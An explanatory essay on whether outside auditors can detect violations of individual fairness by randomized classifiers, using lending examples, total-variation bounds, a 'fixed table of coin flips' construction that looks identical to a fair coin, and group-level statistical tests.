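# Can a randomized classifier's decisions show whether it violates individual fairness?

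## What individual fairness asks of a randomized classifier, and what an auditor sees

Individual fairness requires that automated decisions give people who are alike for the purpose at hand nearly the same chance of a favourable outcome. The usual examples come from lending, hiring, medicine and university admissions. An outside auditor will have trouble checking whether a program meets this standard, because the auditor mostly sees outcomes rather than the chances behind them.

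Two people with nearly identical incomes, debts and repayment histories apply for the same loan, and the lender approves one and refuses the other. One explanation is that the lender uses a hard boundary and the applicants fall on opposite sides of it. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a lender who cares only about expected return approves everyone on one side of a line. The lender may instead have given each applicant a 50% chance of approval and drawn the two decisions independently at random. Those decisions would differ half the time, even though the lender treated both applicants exactly alike.

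Lenders sometimes decide at random whether to approve a loan. PEDL's *Direct and Indirect Impacts of Credit Scoring for SMEs* describes how the Development Bank of the Philippines used software to score small-business applicants from 0 to 100. The bank approved applicants with high scores, refused those with low scores and decided at random for those in the "bubble" in between. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a for-profit microlender on the outskirts of Manila that approved marginal applicants with a preassigned probability. In both cases, the purpose of randomizing was to measure how credit affects borrowers, not to make lending fairer.

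A person's profile x is the set of recorded features that the program takes as input. A policy is a function π that gives each profile a probability π(x) of a favourable decision. The realised decision is the yes or no, 1 or 0, that the program draws for that person. The coin-tossing lender has π(x) = 0.5 for both applicants, and the lender with the hard boundary has π(x) = 1 for one and 0 for the other, but both lenders can produce the same realised decisions.

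### The definition

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives the standard formulation of individual fairness. It uses a similarity metric, a function d(x, x') between 0 and 1 that measures how different two people are for the task. A distance of 0 means that the task gives no reason to tell them apart. A classifier maps each person to a probability distribution over outcomes, and the distributions for any two people must differ by no more than the distance between the people.

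To measure how far two distributions P and Q differ, they use, among other choices, the total variation distance: add up |P(a) − Q(a)| over all outcomes a, and halve the sum. With only two outcomes this becomes very simple. Suppose one applicant has a 0.7 chance of a yes and the other 0.6. Their chances of a yes differ by 0.1. Their chances of a no, 0.3 and 0.4, also differ by 0.1, and half of the total is 0.1. The same thing happens with any numbers, since the chance of a no is always one minus the chance of a yes. For yes-or-no decisions the total variation distance is therefore just |π(x) − π(x')|, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, also point out, and individual fairness comes down to one inequality:

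|π(x) − π(x')| ≤ d(x, x') for every pair of people.

A violation is a pair of individuals for whom the gap in probability exceeds the distance d. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, add a threshold: a policy has an α-violation on a pair if the gap exceeds the distance by more than α. They don't require d to be a metric, only non-negative and symmetric, because they want it to represent the judgements of human auditors, which may not obey the triangle inequality.

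The inequality only limits how differently a policy treats people. A lender who approves everybody satisfies it, and so does one who gives every applicant a 3% chance regardless of merit. It also limits differences in probability, not ratios. If one applicant has a 1% chance of getting a loan and another has a 4% chance, the gap is only 0.03, though the second is four times as likely to get the loan. Dwork and colleagues considered a ratio-based distance that would capture this, and thought it might be better in some respects. Total variation, the difference-based distance, has remained common in later work, and it is the relevant one for what draws reveal.

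### Why the definition needs randomness

Under a deterministic rule, π is always 0 or 1. When the rule gives two people opposite decisions, their values of π differ by 1, which the inequality allows only if they are at the maximum distance from each other. If a chain of applicants, each very similar to the next, starts with an approved person and ends with a refused one, the decision must flip between two neighbours somewhere along the chain, and those two neighbours violate the inequality.

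Suppose a lender uses credit scores, and the similarity metric is the difference in score divided by 100, capped at 1. A cutoff at 650 rejects an applicant with 649 points and approves one with 650. The distance between them is 0.01 and the gap between their chances of approval is 1, so the violation has size 0.99. The lender could instead reject everyone below 600, approve everyone above 700, and approve those in between with probability (score − 600)/100. The same two applicants would then have chances of 0.49 and 0.50, and no pair of applicants would violate the inequality.

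Randomness is not enough by itself, because the probability of approval also has to rise gradually with the score. Suppose the lender used a rule like the Philippine bank's "bubble" and gave everyone between 600 and 699 points a flat 50% chance. The single jump of 1 would become two jumps of 0.5, and the applicants with 699 and 700 points would still form a violation of size 0.49.

Xue and colleagues studied the most rewarding fair policy for a contextual bandit, a program that chooses between actions for one person after another and learns from the results. They capped the difference between two people's probabilities of receiving an action at L times the distance between their features, so a larger L lets the probabilities change more quickly. Assuming a linear model of rewards and some regularity conditions, they proved that the best fair policy randomizes only within a distance 1/L of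 the boundary where the two actions are equally good. Further out, it makes the same deterministic choices as a policy with no fairness constraint. The expected loss of reward falls off as 1/L², because the policy picks the worse action only in a band whose width is of order 1/L, and the difference in reward there is at most of order 1/L. Xue and colleagues also note that this kind of fairness is ex ante, meaning that it holds before the draw, so similar people may still end up with different assignments.

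Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, showed that a deterministic cutoff is no less abrupt when people who fall slightly short can raise their scores. In their model, improving takes effort, and applicants do it when the benefit outweighs the effort. Those close enough to the cutoff raise their scores to it and pass, while those further below don't change. The jump in outcomes therefore moves down to the lowest score from which improving is worthwhile. Under a mild condition on the scoring function, they proved that for any constant, however large, some pair of applicants has a gap in outcome larger than that constant times the distance between them.

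Their remedy is to draw the cutoff at random. An applicant's chance of approval is then the chance that the cutoff falls at or below their score, so capping the cutoff's probability density limits how fast that chance can change with the score. On credit-score data (5,000 points generated from FICO score distributions), the largest ratio of outcome gap to distance fell from 4.42 with the best deterministic cutoff to 0.10 with the most spread-out random one. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. It fell more on a second data set of 18,692 law students, where the classifier had to predict bar exam results, dropping from 0.680 to 0.587 with the loosest cap they tried and to 0.545 with the tightest.

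For the random cutoffs, Zuo and Khalili computed those ratios from probabilities, which they knew because they had built the classifier. An outsider who used realised decisions in the same formula would get misleading ratios, and a perfectly fair lender would repeatedly fail the audit. Under the sloping policy above, applicants with 650 and 651 points have chances of 0.50 and 0.51 and receive opposite decisions half the time. When they do, the observed gap is 1 over a distance of 0.01, which gives a ratio of 100, although the true ratio is 1.

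### Who counts as similar

All of this assumes that a metric is given, but in practice people disagree about it. Dwork and colleagues said that justifying the metric's availability was one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. They thought a regulator might impose a metric or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that any metric in use would most likely be society's best current approximation. A decade later, Bechavod and Roth still considered specifying the metric the major challenge.

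Raw differences between profiles are a poor guide to which people are similar. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young obese person and an old fit person, whose profiles are very different but whose risk of stroke may be close. Somebody has to decide that similarity should be judged by risk of stroke. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, argue that learning the metric from observed data, with no further context, is an ill-posed mathematical problem, and that this bottleneck has kept individual fairness from wide adoption. Their method asks human experts many questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?" and fits a distance function to the answers, allowing for some mistakes. This makes the metric easier to obtain, but it still depends on the experts' judgment, which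 an applicant may dispute.

Suppose, however, that a regulator has published d, and the lender and the applicants accept it. For any two applicants, the auditor can look up how much their chances are allowed to differ. The only unknown left is π, which the auditor has to infer.

### Refuting, certifying and kinds of access

An auditor can use the inequality to try to refute individual fairness or to certify it. Refuting it takes only one pair of people for whom the policy violates the inequality. Certifying it means showing that no pair has a violation larger than a stated size α. The stated size is necessary because no finite amount of data could rule out a gap that exceeds the permitted distance by one part in a billion. Near the end of their paper, Dwork and colleagues remark that their approach could be used to certify fairness or detect unfairness, as well as to enforce fairness.

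How hard either task is depends on what the lender lets the auditor have. The table takes an applicant whose true probability is 0.5.

| Access | What the auditor obtains | For an applicant with π(x) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-only | Profiles, with one realised decision per person | A single 1 or a single 0 |
| Repeat-query | A freshly drawn decision each time the auditor submits the profile | From 100 queries, usually between 40 and 60 approvals |
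| Probability | The value of π(x) for any profile the auditor asks about | The number 0.5 |
| Code and seed | The program, and the random number or key from which it computes its draws | The whole computation behind the decision |

An auditor who can see the classifier's probabilities can show that it violates individual fairness by subtracting the probabilities for two profiles and finding a larger difference than the fairness condition allows. Certifying that the classifier is fair on a fixed list of profiles requires the same arithmetic for every pair, and 10,000 profiles make about 50 million pairs. The auditors in Bechavod and Roth's model have this access. They see the randomized rule itself and object to any pair it treats too differently.

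Real auditors seldom see the probability of a yes directly. In *Fairness Under Composition*, Dwork and Ilvento write the classifier's output as C(u, r), where u is the person and r is the string of random bits. The probability of a yes is the average of C(u, r) over all possible r. An auditor who can see only decisions sees C(u, r) for one r, and usually does not know which r it was. The seed determines r, so an auditor who has both the code and the seed can rerun the decision exactly (whether fairness should then be judged by the policy or by the fixed outcome is a separate dispute). An auditor who has only the code can supply their own random bits and draw as many decisions as they like.

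*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) treats it as common for an auditor to have no access to the model, its training data, its code or its documentation, and so to rely on querying it. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor also queries a deployed classifier, and may receive its confidence scores as well. Both papers model the classifier as a fixed function from profiles to 0 or 1. Such a classifier always gives the same answer for the same profile, so repeating a query gives the auditor new information only if the classifier is randomized.

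A program's confidence scores can differ from its approval probabilities, π(x). Suppose it gives two similar applicants scores of 0.49 and 0.51 and approves everyone above 0.5. The scores differ by only 0.02, but the probabilities of approval are 0 and 1. An auditor who compared the scores would clear a policy whose violation is nearly the largest possible.

Decisions alone can sometimes show that a classifier violates individual fairness, but they cannot show that it is fair without further assumptions. One reason is that a policy might be fair to everyone in the records yet give no chance of a favorable decision to some profile that has not yet appeared. Missing profiles are only part of the problem, and explaining the rest requires one tool from statistics.

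### A limit on every test

Suppose an auditor has to decide whether a classifier is using a particular fair policy or a particular unfair one. The auditor collects data and then either raises an alarm or does not. Raising an alarm when the policy is fair is a false alarm, and failing to raise one when it is unfair is a miss. The total variation distance limits how well any such test can do. The definition of fairness used this distance to compare the outcomes of two people, but here D is the distance between the whole data sets that the two policies would produce.

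Any test the auditor uses amounts to a list of data sets that trigger the alarm. The false-alarm rate is the probability of that list under the fair policy, and the miss rate is one minus its probability under the unfair policy. The two rates therefore sum to one minus the difference between the list's two probabilities. The total variation distance D is the largest difference any list can achieve, so the two rates sum to at least 1 − D for every test. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a graduate text, uses the slightly stronger fact that the best possible test reaches 1 − D exactly.

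Suppose an auditor sees one decision and must judge whether an applicant's chance of approval is 0.5 or 0.9. Then D is 0.4, and the two error rates sum to at least 0.6. The rule "say 0.9 if the lender approves" attains this minimum, with a false alarm half the time and a miss one time in ten. If the auditor instead sees ten fresh decisions on the same profile, the best rule is to say 0.9 after eight or more approvals, and the error rates sum to about 0.12.

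If D is 0, the rates sum to at least 1, and an auditor could do just as well by ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random. Two policies are indistinguishable when D is zero or very close to it for the data the auditor can get. If D is 0 for a fair policy and an unfair one, an auditor who accuses the fair lender at most 5% of the time will let the unfair lender go at least 95% of the time. A better statistic or a faster computer would not help, because the bound covers every test of the same data.

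## One decision per person: a fair coin against a fixed table of coin flips

A lender can violate individual fairness by a large margin without single decisions revealing it, as two imaginary lenders illustrate. The first lender, following policy F, tosses a fair coin independently for each applicant and approves on heads, so π(x) = 1/2 for every profile x. The second lender, following policy T, lists every possible profile in a table before it opens, tosses a fair coin for each row, and writes 1 for heads or 0 for tails. It then looks up each applicant's profile and follows the entry.

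Policy F has no violation, because every gap is 0. Under policy T, π(x) is the entry in the table, so it is always 0 or 1. Two different profiles have opposite entries with probability 1/2, however similar they are, so about half of all close pairs have a gap of 1. If such a pair is at a distance of 0.01, its violation is 0.99.

Before the second lender tossed its coins, every profile had an even chance of a 1. By opening day, the table is fixed, and the lender would refuse an applicant whose entry is 0 every time they applied. The policy in question uses the finished table.

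### Why the decisions look alike

Suppose an auditor gets the records of three applicants with different profiles. There are eight possible sets of decisions, from 000 to 111. Under F, each set has probability 1/8 because the lender tossed three independent coins. Under T, each set also has probability 1/8, because the decisions come from three different rows of the table, which the lender filled by tossing three independent coins. The records don't include when the lender tossed the coins, which is the only difference between the two cases.

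The same holds for n applicants with distinct profiles. Under F, every string of n decisions has probability 1/2ⁿ. Under T, every string also has probability 1/2ⁿ, averaged over all the tables the lender might have produced. The profiles come from the same population in both cases and are independent of the table. The two data sets therefore have the same distribution, and the total variation distance D between them is 0.

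Counting how often near-twins get opposite decisions does not distinguish F from T. If we sort 1,000 applicants into 500 pairs of near-twins, the number of pairs with opposite decisions averages 250 under both, with a standard deviation of about 11.

An auditor with a copy of the table could easily tell the lenders apart by checking the decisions against it. T's decisions would always match, while F's would match 20 entries in a row less than once in a million times. The result therefore applies only to tests the auditor chooses without knowing the table. Since D is 0, the two error rates of any such test sum to 1 on average over all tables. A test can do better than this against some tables only by doing worse against others.

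Nearly all of these tables are unfair. If 1,000 profiles form a chain in which each is close to the next, only two of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables, all 1s and all 0s, have no violation.

This also means the auditor can't reliably certify a fair lender. Suppose the auditor issues certificates stating that no pair has a violation above 0.5, and wants to give one to an unfair lender at most 5% of the time. F produces the same data as T on average, so the auditor can certify F only about 5% of the time too. Collecting more records doesn't help if every profile is different.

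The same argument came up in a dispute about predicting violent crime. Hart and colleagues had used data on 608 violent offenders to argue that risk scores were of little use for individuals. For one risk category, they put the group's risk of reoffending between 27% and 44%, but an individual's risk between 3% and 91%. In *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, Imrey and Dawid (2015) replied that data with one outcome per offender cannot support any interval for a truly individual risk. They compared a population in which everybody has a 60% risk with one in which 60% are certain to reoffend and 40% never will. If a researcher picks two people at random, the chances that both, exactly one or neither will reoffend are 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16 in either population. Imrey and Dawid concluded that only repeated observations of the same people could distinguish the two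 populations.

Asking the lender for its probabilities and comparing them with the approval rate would not expose T either. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, describes two weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One always gives a 50% chance of rain. The other has a crystal ball, always gives 0% or 100%, and is always right. Both are calibrated, meaning that among days with the same forecast, the share with rain matches the forecast. Similarly, if the lender with the table claimed that every applicant had a 50% chance of approval, an approval rate of about 50% would seem to confirm the claim.

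Dawid argues that an individual's probability always depends on what information one takes into account. An auditor who has never seen the table should forecast 1/2 for every applicant to either lender, while someone who has the table should forecast 0 or 1 for each applicant to T. Individual fairness constrains the probabilities in the lender's policy, which can be 0 for one applicant and 1 for another even when the auditor's best forecast is 1/2 for both.

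### When two applicants share a profile

The argument so far holds only if every applicant has a different profile. Two applicants with the same profile always get the same decision under T but get opposite decisions half the time under F, so an auditor can use repeated profiles to tell T from F. How much this helps depends on how common repeated profiles are.

Suppose there are M equally likely profiles and n applicants arrive independently. They form n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair shares a profile with probability 1/M. The probability of at least one repeat is therefore at most n(n−1)/(2M). Without a repeat, the decisions have the same distribution under F and T, so the distance between the two data sets can be no larger than the probability of a repeat:

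D ≤ n(n−1)/(2M).

An application form with ten fields and eight possible answers to each allows 8¹⁰ profiles, or about one billion. With 1,000 applicants and M = one billion, the bound is about 0.0005, so the error rates of any test sum to at least 0.9995, hardly better than guessing. With M = one million, the bound for 1,000 applicants is about 0.5, which is too weak to be very informative, and for 1,415 or more applicants it exceeds 1 and places no limit on how well a test can do.

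The actual distance is smaller than the bound, because F also gives two applicants with the same profile the same decision half the time. For 1,000 applicants and one million profiles, D is about 0.22.

Real applicants are not spread evenly over all the profiles that a form allows. Lee and Barber (2021) point out in *Distribution-free inference for regression* that most combinations of features may be extremely unlikely, in which case far fewer profiles would cover most of the population. Applicants would then share a profile more often than the number of possible profiles suggests.

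Even so, repeats give much less help against smaller violations. Suppose the second lender fills its table with 0.4s and 0.6s instead of 0s and 1s, again choosing each entry by a fair coin toss. It then approves each applicant with the probability in the table, using a fresh draw each time. About half of all close pairs now have a gap of 0.2. Two applicants with the same profile get matching decisions with probability 0.52, compared with 0.50 under F, so a repeat provides very little evidence. Lee and Barber proved a bound that covers this case. If the entries are 1/2 + ε or 1/2 − ε and the M profiles are equally likely, then

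D ≤ 2nε²/√M.

For 1,000 applicants, one million profiles and ε = 0.1, this comes to 0.02. An auditor with these records might have some chance of noticing a table of 0s and 1s, but almost none of noticing a table of 0.4s and 0.6s.

### Policies with other approval rates

The construction also works for policies that don't approve half of all applicants. Given any policy π, the lender draws a random value Z(x) between 0 and 1 with mean π(x) for each profile x, independently across profiles. The lender records these values in a table and from then on approves applicants with profile x with probability Z(x).

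A single applicant with profile x still has probability π(x) of approval, averaged over the possible values of Z(x). The lender drew these values independently, so decisions for applicants with different profiles are still independent. If the auditor sees one decision per profile, the data therefore have the same distribution whether the lender uses π(x) or Z(x).

The fair lender from earlier approves applicants with a probability that rises in a straight line from 0 at a credit score of 600 to 1 at 700. Suppose that only the score counts for similarity, but each profile also contains other details, such as a phone number. Another lender could use a fixed table with one row per full profile, where each entry was set to 1 (approve) with the fair lender's probability for that profile, and to 0 (deny) otherwise. At a score of 650, about half the applicants would have a 1 and half a 0, although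 the distance between any two of them is 0. The approval rate would still rise with the score along the same straight line.

How much a lender can hide this way depends on how far π(x) is from 0 and 1. If π(x) is 0, Z(x) must also be 0, because a random value between 0 and 1 can average 0 only if it is always 0. If everyone's probability is 0.02, a table of 0s and 1s can still contain violations of nearly 1, but only about 4% of close pairs have opposite entries. The lender could instead fill the table with equal numbers of 0s and 0.04s, giving half of all close pairs a gap of 0.04.

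### Estimating one applicant's probability

An auditor might set aside fairness and just try to estimate the probability for one new applicant. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied how precise such an estimate can be. The auditor has the profiles and decisions of n past applicants and must produce a confidence interval for π(x), where x is the profile of a new applicant from the same population. An interval is distribution-free at the 90% level if it contains the true probability at least 90% of the time, whatever the policy and the population of applicants. The 90% is an average over new applicants, so the interval may contain the true probability less often for some kinds of people if it does so often enough for the rest.

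Barber assumed that no single profile has a positive probability, as when a feature varies continuously, so profiles essentially never repeat. Her first theorem is that any distribution-free 90% interval for π(x) must then also contain the new applicant's realised decision at least 90% of the time. Even if π(x) = 1/2 for everyone and there are a million records, an interval such as 0.49 to 0.51 fails this requirement, because every decision is 0 or 1.

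The theorem follows from a more general lemma. If a random value between 0 and 1 has mean π(x) given the new applicant's profile, and is drawn without using the interval, then the interval must contain it at least 90% of the time. Both the realised decision and an entry Z(x) from the tables described above are such values.

The proof of the lemma uses a table. Barber draws a long list of M profiles, attaches a random value with the right mean to each, and treats the list as an entire population. The attached values are the true approval probabilities in that population, so a distribution-free interval must contain them at least 90% of the time. But n applicants picked from a long enough list will almost certainly have distinct profiles, and their decisions then look just like decisions from the original policy. This changes the coverage by at most n²/M, which approaches zero as the list grows.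 Barber remarks that the probabilities in the list may be highly nonsmooth even if the original policy is smooth.

Her second theorem gives a lower bound on the interval's expected length. Proving the case π(x) = 1/2 takes one more step. If the random value in the lemma is uniform between 0 and 1, its mean is 1/2, and the probability that an interval contains it is the interval's length. This probability must be at least 0.9, so the expected length must also be at least 0.9, however many records the auditor has.

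An auditor can do equally well by ignoring the data and reporting the whole range from 0 to 1 with probability 0.9 and an empty set otherwise. The reported set contains the true probability exactly 90% of the time for any policy, and its expected length is 0.9.

The interval can be shorter when everyone's probability is closer to 0, because a fixed table of coin flips then assigns 0 to more people. If everyone has the same probability p, with p at most 1/2, Barber's bound at 90% coverage is 1 − 0.05/p for p above 0.1, and 5p for p up to 0.1. By symmetry, the bound is the same for 1 − p.

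| Everyone's true probability | Close pairs with opposite entries in a table of 0s and 1s | Lower bound on the expected length of a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | 37.5% | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 18% | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 3.9% | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

If the probabilities vary from person to person but stay between p and 1 − p, the expected length is still at least the bound for p. Barber also constructed distribution-free intervals. If some algorithm can learn π accurately, the length of these intervals approaches the bound as the data grow, so another method could improve on them only slightly.

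Lee and Barber extended the analysis to populations in which profiles repeat. They found that distribution-free intervals can become short only if the number of profiles that cover most of the population is well below n². For 1,000 applicants, that means well below one million, which is also roughly where the repeat bound stops being useful. Their lower bound holds even if we know exactly how common each profile is, because the proof relies only on uncertainty about the decisions.

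### Assuming that the policy is smooth

The decisions fit T as well as they fit F, so an auditor who rules out T because no real lender uses a table of coin flips is relying on a belief about lenders. Lenders use scoring formulas, and the auditor may reasonably believe that a formula treats an income of 40,000 much like one of 40,001. That may well be true, although a short program can imitate a random table without storing it.

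Such beliefs are very useful if they are correct. If the policy follows a logistic model, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, the typical error in estimating π(x) falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many records. A weaker assumption is that π is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the gap in π between two profiles is at most some constant times the distance between them. Barber cites a rate of n^(−1/(2+k)) for this case, where k is the number of features. With ten features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as many records. If π is also smooth in a stronger sense, the rate improves to n^(−2/(4+k)), and halving the error takes 128 times as many.

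Assuming smoothness can make an audit of individual fairness circular, however. The fairness condition, |π(x) − π(x')| ≤ d(x, x'), is itself a Lipschitz condition with constant 1 under the similarity metric d. An auditor who assumes this condition to estimate π, and then reports that the estimates show no violation, has assumed what the audit was supposed to test.

The auditor could assume something weaker, for instance that gaps are at most five times the distance. This would allow violations, so the audit would no longer be entirely circular. To estimate π(x) for one applicant, the auditor could average the decisions of 1,000 others within a distance of 0.01. The assumption puts each of their probabilities within 0.05 of π(x), and chance adds an error of about 0.03. If half of the 1,000 got a loan, the auditor would conclude that π(x) is between about 0.42 and 0.58. With enough such estimates,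 the auditor could certify that no pair has a violation above some moderate size.

The same calculation applied to T would usually give about the same answer, 0.42 to 0.58, for applicants whose true probability is 0 or 1, and the auditor couldn't detect the mistake from the decisions. The assumption also rules out large violations between very similar people, the main concern of individual fairness, before the auditor looks at any records. For two applicants at a distance of 0.01, it limits the gap to 0.05 and the violation to 0.04.

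In general, the data can't show which constant to use. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, discuss this for a closely related problem, estimating an unknown curve from noisy data under a limit on one of its derivatives. Citing earlier impossibility results, they explain that a researcher has to state the limit in advance because, without further assumptions, no method can estimate it from the data and keep the stated coverage for every curve it is supposed to handle. They add that researchers who use methods that seem to avoid this choice still make it implicitly.

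The choice can change what a study finds. Armstrong and Kolesár reanalysed a well-known study of US counties that received help in applying for funds from Head Start, a programme for young children. The study had found a large and significant effect on child mortality. The reanalysis found much more uncertainty than the study had reported, unless one assumed, very optimistically, that the underlying curve was close to a straight line.

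Allowing for a possible bias also makes real differences harder to detect. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals* (Freeman, 2026) calculates this loss of power for intervals that researchers widen by the largest bias they consider possible. Around any hypothesised value there is a "dead zone", extending twice the maximum bias in each direction. If the true value lies in that zone, no valid test can be relied on to reject the hypothesised one. In the lending example the maximum bias is 0.05, so an auditor testing whether π(x) is 0.5 could not count on noticing a true value of 0.41 or 0.59, however many applicants within a distance of 0.01 were included in the average. A narrower group would reduce the bias, but only if the assumed constant of five is right.

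Data can show that a curve is not smooth, but they cannot show that it is. *Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable* (2016), which covers studies that compare people just above and just below a cutoff, explains that the data can provide a lower limit on the smoothness constant but not an upper limit. If the lower limit exceeds the constant a researcher has assumed, the assumption is wrong. *Nonparametric Regression, Confidence Regions and Regularization* (2007) gives a numerical example with noisy data from a sine curve. The curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends, reached 157.9, and the data alone were enough to conclude that it reached at least 115.0.

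Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, showed that this asymmetry is common. A statistician can be 95% confident that a distribution has at least three peaks, but generally not that it has at most three. Three large peaks in the data would be unlikely if the distribution had fewer, but it could always have more that are too small to show up in the sample.

The same applies to an auditor testing the Lipschitz constant of π. If a lender refuses a thousand applicants just below a score of 650 and approves a thousand just above it, the decisions are strong evidence that the constant is greater than 1, which means the policy violates individual fairness. But if the policy could be a table like T, no set of decisions with only one per profile could show that the constant is 1 or less.

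## A lender's records: groups of similar applicants and repeated profiles

An auditor can sometimes show from a lender's records, with very few assumptions, that the lender violates individual fairness. In an invented example, a lender has a northern and a southern branch, and the similarity metric is again the difference in credit score divided by 100, capped at 1. The auditor selects all applicants with scores from 648 to 653, so no two are more than D = 0.05 apart. Of these applicants, the northern branch approved 1,240 of the 2,000 it served (62%), and the southern branch approved 960 of its 2,000 (48%).

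### Comparing average approval rates

If the policy is individually fair, any northern applicant's chance of approval exceeds any southern applicant's by at most 0.05. The same limit applies to the average difference over all four million north-south pairs, so the mean chance in the north can exceed the mean in the south by at most 0.05. The approval rates differ by 0.14, which is 0.09 more than this limit.

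Luck could explain part of this. If the lender made an independent draw for each applicant, the standard error of the difference (its typical random error) is

√(0.62 × 0.38/2,000 + 0.48 × 0.52/2,000) ≈ 0.0156.

The excess of 0.09 is about 5.8 standard errors. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the random error in averages of independent draws for any sample size, a fair policy would produce an excess this large with probability less than one in ten million. The auditor can conclude that the policy violates individual fairness.

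The standard error formula assumes that everyone at a branch has the same chance of approval. If their chances vary around the same average, the approval rate is less random, because an applicant with a chance of 0 or 1 adds no randomness, so 0.0156 is if anything too large. The formula also assumes that decisions are independent, which matters more. If each branch tossed one coin every morning and used the result for all of that day's applicants, a fair policy would produce a difference of 0.14 much more often.

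The auditor can also be 95% confident that the mean chances differ by at least 0.114. Some pair must then have a gap at least that large, which exceeds the allowed 0.05 by at least 0.064. Because no gap can exceed 1, at least 270,000 of the four million pairs must have gaps above 0.05 for the average to reach 0.114, though the auditor doesn't know which ones.

Individual fairness allows the two branches' approval rates to differ by up to 0.05, so an auditor needs to test whether the difference exceeds 0.05, not whether the rates are equal. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, developed tests for whether a group's disparity exceeds a stated tolerance. They set the false-alarm rate for the hardest acceptable case, a disparity exactly equal to the tolerance. If that rate is 5%, the rate for any smaller disparity falls towards zero as records accumulate. They call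 this approach "violation certification", which means refuting fairness rather than certifying it. They also designed more sensitive tests for early warnings, which give more false alarms when the disparity is at the tolerance. A regulator might use those to decide which lenders to inspect, but not to accuse one. Their method treats the rate used for comparison as known or very precisely estimated, so it would need adapting to compare two branches of equal size.

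### Groups with a wider range of scores

The simple comparison works only for narrow groups. If both branches served applicants with scores from 600 to 700, some northern applicants would be at distance 1 from some southern ones, so the limit on the difference in means would be 1, which no lender could exceed.

Dwork and colleagues gave a better limit. Their method matches northern applicants with southern ones so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. This average is called the earthmover distance. Under individual fairness, the chances of two matched people can differ by no more than the distance between them, so the two groups' mean chances can differ by no more than the earthmover distance. If both branches have the same spread of scores, that distance is 0, and any difference in approval rates too large to be luck refutes fairness. If every northern score is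 three points higher than its southern match, the limit is 0.03. Dwork and colleagues also proved that, for a metric between 0 and 1, some individually fair policy reaches this limit exactly, so an auditor who used a lower limit could wrongly accuse a fair lender.

### Passing the comparison

An unfair lender can pass this test easily. Suppose scores at both branches are evenly spread from 600 to 700, and the northern branch approves only applicants above 650 while the southern branch approves only those below. Both approve half of their applicants. But a northern applicant with a score of 690 is certain to be approved and a southern applicant with the same score is certain to be refused, which is the largest possible violation. Dwork and colleagues report something similar in hiring, where some firms are audited on whether they interview enough minority candidates and take less care to invite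 the strongest of them.

The auditor could catch this lender by comparing only applicants with scores above 650. The table of coin flips is harder to detect, because every group the auditor can describe without seeing the table will have an approval rate of about 50%.

If the true difference between the two branches' means were 0.07, the excess over 0.05 would be only 1.3 standard errors, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would miss it more than half the time. With enough records, the auditor could certify that the means differ by at most some stated amount, but that would not show how differently the classifier treats any particular pair of applicants.

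### Choosing the groups after seeing the decisions

An auditor who chooses the groups after seeing the decisions can make any lender look unfair. In the extreme case, the auditor puts all approved applicants in one group and all refused applicants in the other, and finds approval rates of 100% and 0%. A more honest auditor who tries grouping by branch, gender, age, day of application and so on, and reports only the largest difference, makes the same mistake to a lesser degree.

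The simplest correction is to list the comparisons in advance and divide the permitted false-alarm rate by their number. With groups of 2,000 and a total false-alarm rate of 5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires an excess of 0.039 for a single comparison, 0.070 for a thousand and 0.092 for a million. The excess of 0.09 between the two branches would still refute fairness even if it were the largest found in half a million planned comparisons. The auditor could also use half of the records to look for a suspicious pair of groups and the other half to test it. If the approval rates were the same in the second half, the excess would be about 4.1 standard errors.

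Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, give a correction that accounts for how much the groups overlap. They resample the records many times with replacement and measure how far each group's average moves from its original value. They use the largest movement in each sample, scaled for group size, to calculate a margin of error that covers all the groups at once. An auditor can then pick out the worst group after looking at the data, as long as the collection of groups, which can be infinite, was fixed in advance.

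Cherian and Candès also offer a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected share of an auditor's flags that are false. They applied it to COMPAS, a program for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, using records of 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups in which people who did not reoffend had been labeled high-risk at least five percentage points more often than average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. They argue that a false flag does less harm than a false certificate of fairness. A lender facing a fine might disagree, but the weaker guarantee still gives a perfectly fair lender substantial protection. Every flag against such a lender is false, so the share of false flags is 1 whenever there is a flag, and limiting the expected share to 10% means the chance of any flag is at most 10%.

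### Averages over many sets of pairs

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, proposed a relaxation of individual fairness that applies to averages over sets of pairs. They call it metric multifairness. It starts with a collection of sets, each containing pairs of people, and requires for every set S that

average of |π(x) − π(x')| over S ≤ average of d(x, x') over S + τ,

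where τ is a small tolerance. If every possible pair forms a set of its own, this is ordinary individual fairness with a tolerance of τ. Larger sets make the requirement weaker but easier to enforce.

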